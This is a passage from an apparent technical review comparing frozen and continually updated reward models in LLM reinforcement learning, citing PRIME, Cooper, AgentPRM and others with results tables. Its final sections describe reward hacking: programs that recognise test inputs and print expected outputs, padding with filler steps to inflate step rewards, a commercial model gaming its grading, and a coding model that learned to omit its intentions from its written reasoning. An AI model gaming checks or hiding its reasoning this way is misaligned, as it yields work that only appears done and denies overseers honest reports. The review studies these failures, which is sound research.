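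The token rewards are one batch out of date, because the reward model scores the responses before it trains on them. Cui and colleagues tried scoring the responses again after the update. This made the reward model more accurate, but the policy did about as well either way, so a delay of one batch seems harmless.

### Updated and fixed reward models in PRIME

In the main experiment, the policy, the reward model and the reference model all started as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Every token reward was therefore zero at first, and if the reward model had been frozen, these rewards would have stayed at zero and added nothing to the checked results. After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME's updated reward model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for a policy trained on checked results alone. Both started at 28.8%. The policy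 trained with PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps.

A frozen evaluator that gives every token zero is a weak baseline, so for a harder comparison Cui and colleagues trained a reward model in advance on about 500,000 examples that other language models had generated. They used it in two runs and updated it in only one. To measure its accuracy, they paired correct and wrong responses from the current policy and counted how often the reward model scored the correct one higher. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated model's rose. The run with updates also produced a better policy. The paper plots these differences but doesn't give the numbers.

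The reward model that started as a copy of the policy did better than either version of the pretrained one. Cui and colleagues suggest it did better because it had trained only on the policy's own responses.

The paper does not report a collapse in the frozen run like those seen with frozen preference models. Checking the final answers probably prevented one, since a response that scored well with the reward model still lost credit if its answer was wrong. The KL penalty cannot explain the lack of a collapse, because its coefficient was zero in all the experiments.

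Using PRIME's evaluator only to forecast results, as PPO uses its critic, gave an average benchmark score of 36.6%. PPO with its usual critic scored 35.8%, and PPO with the evaluator's token scores added to the reward scored 39.4%. The evaluator therefore helped most when its scores were part of the reward, which is also where it is easiest to exploit.

### A reward model that had the answer in front of it

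*Cooper*, by Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), is a stricter test because the policy receives only the reward model's score. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model takes the question, the correct answer and the policy's response, and estimates whether the response is right. The researchers first trained it on about 58,700 responses from 11 language models, keeping only those on which a rule-based checker and a language-model judge agreed.

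During reinforcement learning, the policy generates 16 responses to each question and trains on the reward model's scores with GRPO. The reward model then trains on a correct and an incorrect response to the question, which raises the correct one's score relative to the other's. The correct response comes from the policy and is accepted by the rule. An assistant model creates the incorrect one by rewriting that response to reach a wrong answer, which the rule must reject.

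The table gives the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.93 | 38.50 |
| Fixed reward model | 38.91 | 24.80 |
| Rule-based check | 57.48 | 42.19 |
| Updated reward model | 58.02 | 42.69 |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy improved until about step 120. Its average reward then jumped to nearly 1, and its accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%. With the updated reward model, the average reward stayed around 0.5. The damage from the fixed model may be greater than the paper's table suggests, because the table reports an average score of 38.91 for that run, but the five individual scores average 29.17.

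The fixed reward model was exploited even though it had the correct answer, and ordinary test accuracy did not reveal this weakness. The model scored 89.42% on a standard test before reinforcement learning, and the updated version stayed at about 89.7% throughout, yet the resulting policies differed by at least 19 points.

But the updated reward model beat the plain rule by only about half a point on each base model. When Hong and colleagues rounded its scores to right or wrong, the advantage on Qwen shrank to 0.38 points. Updating prevented the collapse, but in this setting a developer could also have avoided it by using the rule alone, losing almost no accuracy.

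The negative examples also differ from the losses that correct AlphaZero. An AlphaZero loss comes from the overrated position itself, whereas an assistant model writes Cooper's wrong answers. This choice makes sense because 204 of the 738 responses that the rule rejected in a preliminary test were correct. Using the policy's own rejected responses might therefore have trained the reward model to give many correct answers low scores.

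However, this means the reward model never trains on the policy's actual exploits as negative examples, so it is unclear why the updates worked. The exploits may have resembled the rewritten answers, or the reward model may have changed too quickly for the policy to exploit any one error for long. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that artificially altered steps can contain superficial clues. A reward model could learn to spot those clues and still miss the mistakes a policy makes on its own.

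### Outcome labels did not protect a frozen evaluator

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method, AgentPRM, uses an evaluator that predicts how likely the task is to succeed after a given action. The evaluator's training labels are averages of real results, so if the Llama model took an action in the same situation in four attempts and three succeeded, the label is 0.75, ignoring a discount for later rewards.

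This evaluator predicts something close to what AlphaZero's value head predicts, but AgentPRM updates it only between rounds. In each round, the current policy attempts the tasks, the evaluator trains on the results, and the policy then trains against the frozen evaluator for several hundred steps. A KL penalty keeps the policy close to the previous round's version, because that version's attempts supplied the evaluator's training labels.

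Choudhury trained a policy against an evaluator fitted to 10,000 attempts. The policy's success rate fell from 82% to 70% after 400 steps, while the evaluator's score kept rising. Every label came from a real result, so mistaken raters cannot explain the fall. Choudhury also trained several evaluators on different parts of the data, but all their scores kept rising, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

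Repeated refitting raised the success rate on unfamiliar tasks from 64.9% to 73.9% in the first round, 85.8% in the second and 88.1% in the third. Within each round the rate levelled off, which Choudhury attributes to the policy exploiting the evaluator, and the next refit allowed further progress. The last gain was small, possibly because the model was near the limit of its capacity.

The effect of larger samples is less clear. Choudhury set out to compare evaluators trained on 10,000 and 70,000 attempts, but plots reward hacking only for the smaller sample. The paper also says in one place that the success rates from the repeated rounds are based on 10,000 attempts per round, and in another that they are based on 70,000.

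Another experiment offers indirect evidence. With 10,000 attempts, the success rate dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then mixed the evaluator's labels with estimates based on 70,000 attempts by a reference policy that succeeded 65% of the time. Training became much more stable, and the new policy reached 82%. Many results from an older policy can therefore stabilize training when the evaluator has few recent results. However, the added estimates also measured a slightly different quantity, which was how much each action improved on the reference policy's usual result.

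### Fixed and updated evaluators compared

The next table sets these experiments beside earlier ones. "Fixed" includes evaluators that researchers froze for a long stretch between refits.

| Study | Labels | Fixed evaluator | Updated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Simulated preferences | True quality rose, then fell | Not tested |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Simulated preferences | Much worse results in three of nine Atari games | Exploits appeared but did not last |
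| Bai and colleagues | Human preferences | Weaker policy with only the original data | Raters preferred the policy trained with fresher data |
| Wolf and colleagues | Simulated preferences | Quality collapsed in the first round | No collapse by the fourth round when the policy restarted each time |
| Asghari and colleagues | Simulated preferences | Needed 200,000 labels for its best win rate | Matched it with under 20,000 well-chosen labels |
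| Cui and colleagues | Checked answers | Evaluator became less accurate | Evaluator became more accurate and trained a better policy |
| Hong and colleagues | Checked answers | Accuracy collapsed | Slightly better than the rule alone |
| Choudhury | Task results | Success fell from 82% to 70% | Success rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds |
| Silver and colleagues (AlphaZero) | Game results | Not tested | Lost none of 100 games against Stockfish |

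Fixed evaluators did worse than retrained ones in every study that tested both, whichever kind of label they had learned from. This is good evidence that the timing of labels matters separately from their source. The table is weaker evidence about the effect of the source, because only Bai and colleagues used human raters and the simulated raters were right by definition.

### How many corrections each policy update gets

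Checkable answers also make it practical to correct the reward model often. PRIME's policy generated about 606,000 responses over 592 steps, and a program could check them all. A person who spent three minutes on each would need about 30,000 hours.

For chess, the AlphaZero paper gives 44 million self-play games and 700,000 training steps, which is about 63 new results per step. For Go, 21 million games give about 30 per step. The same calculation for other methods gives:

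| Method | New labels per policy update | Policy updates between evaluator updates |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | About 63 game results | 1 |
| PRIME | Up to 1,024 checked responses | 1 |
| Cooper | Up to one pair per question | 1 |
| Online RLHF (Asghari and colleagues) | 32 choices | 2 |
| AgentPRM, with 10,000 attempts | 25 task results | About 400 |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | One choice per six updates | 6,000 |

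Online RLHF takes two policy optimization steps for each batch of 64 labels, or 32 labels per update. Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels between refits, 400 times as many as in one online batch.

AgentPRM and online RLHF collect similar numbers of labels per policy update, but AgentPRM collects its labels in one block before policy training begins. Its policy then has hundreds of steps to find errors in the reward model, with no new results to correct them. This suggests that the gap between corrections matters at least as much as the total number of labels. These counts are only a rough guide because some updates change the policy much more than others. A better measure would be how far the policy moves between corrections, for example in nats.

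The amount of information in each label also differs between the systems. A chess result applies to every position in the game, whereas a rater's choice covers two responses. PRIME's count is larger partly because a single right-or-wrong mark gives little information about a long answer.

### Using checked tasks to train a judge for unchecked ones

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to extend the benefit of checkable tasks to these requests in its Kimi K2 model (2025). It kept training the model's critic on the policy's latest attempts at checkable tasks, and used the same critic to judge open-ended responses against written criteria.

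Moonshot's approach depends on the critic's judgement carrying over from tasks with checkable answers to open-ended ones. Practice with checked solutions may help a critic notice unsupported claims in an essay. It is less likely to teach the critic to penalise flattery, because flattery does not change whether a mathematical answer is correct. Researchers could test this by training one policy with an updated critic and another with a frozen one, then asking careful readers to compare their open-ended responses.

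*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains a critic alongside an agent. The critic gives the agent written feedback on its first attempt at a task, and the agent tries again. These second attempts improved more than attempts without feedback, and the relative advantage was larger late in training. This fits the idea that the critic improves with the agent, but the comparison was with no critic, so it does not isolate the effect of updating the critic.

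*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains critics for tasks without checkable answers. One of its rewards is 1 if a response gets better after the critic's advice, 0.5 if it stays about equal and 0 if it gets worse. This reward resembles an outcome label, but a language model judges the change, so any bias in the judge passes into the critic.

Other researchers still use frozen critics where checking is slow. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a critic predicts, without running an experiment, whether an idea for improving a machine-learning system will work. In one test, the policy trained only on the frozen critic's verdicts. The critic judged each idea several times, and the idea earned +1 if the majority verdict was "improve" and −1 otherwise. Taking more votes improved results on at least two tasks, but it cannot remove an error that the critic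 makes every time. The runs comparing vote counts also lasted only 40 steps, which may have been too short to reveal a collapse, since Cooper's fixed reward model did not fail until about step 120.

### Policies can game the check too

An evaluator trained on checked answers learns whatever the check rewards. Suppose a program recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem. It passes every test, so z is 1, and PRIME's reward model learns to favour the tokens that implement the trick. More updates would make the model favour those tokens more reliably.

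Cui and colleagues call exact matching against a known answer an "unhackable" reward, but they also note that rewarding only final answers can encourage faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly. A policy that guesses on four-option questions will be right a quarter of the time, and the check will reward the reasoning behind those correct guesses.

When a policy produces many attempts, wrongly accepting a bad answer does more lasting harm than wrongly rejecting a good one. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for best-of-n sampling with a judge that only accepts or rejects. If a share p of responses is correct and the judge accepts every correct response plus a share α of the wrong ones, the chance of selecting a correct response approaches

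p / (p + (1 − p)α)

as n grows. Rejecting some correct responses without accepting any wrong ones only increases the number of samples needed.

In the Cooper study, the language-model judge agreed with the true labels 94% of the time and the rule only 80%. But the judge accepted 10.6% of wrong answers, compared with 2.7% for the rule. If 30% of a policy's responses were correct, about 91% of those the rule accepted would be correct, compared with 80% for the judge. The rule is therefore safer for selecting among many responses, despite being less accurate overall. The share of wrong answers accepted can be higher in training than these figures suggest, because a policy can learn which wrong answers a checker accepts.

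Scoring individual steps gives a policy more opportunities to exploit the evaluator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that work on a method called PURE found that adding up imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors. For example, if an evaluator overrates a harmless filler step by 0.1, a policy can gain a full point by writing ten such steps.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that this commercial model also tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Even rare attempts can matter when they succeed, because the optimizer makes rewarded behaviour more common. If one response in 10,000 contained a successful trick, a run the size of PRIME's would include about 60 such responses even if the rate never rose.

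Penalizing signs of gaming can make the gaming harder to detect, as Baker and colleagues found when their coding model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.
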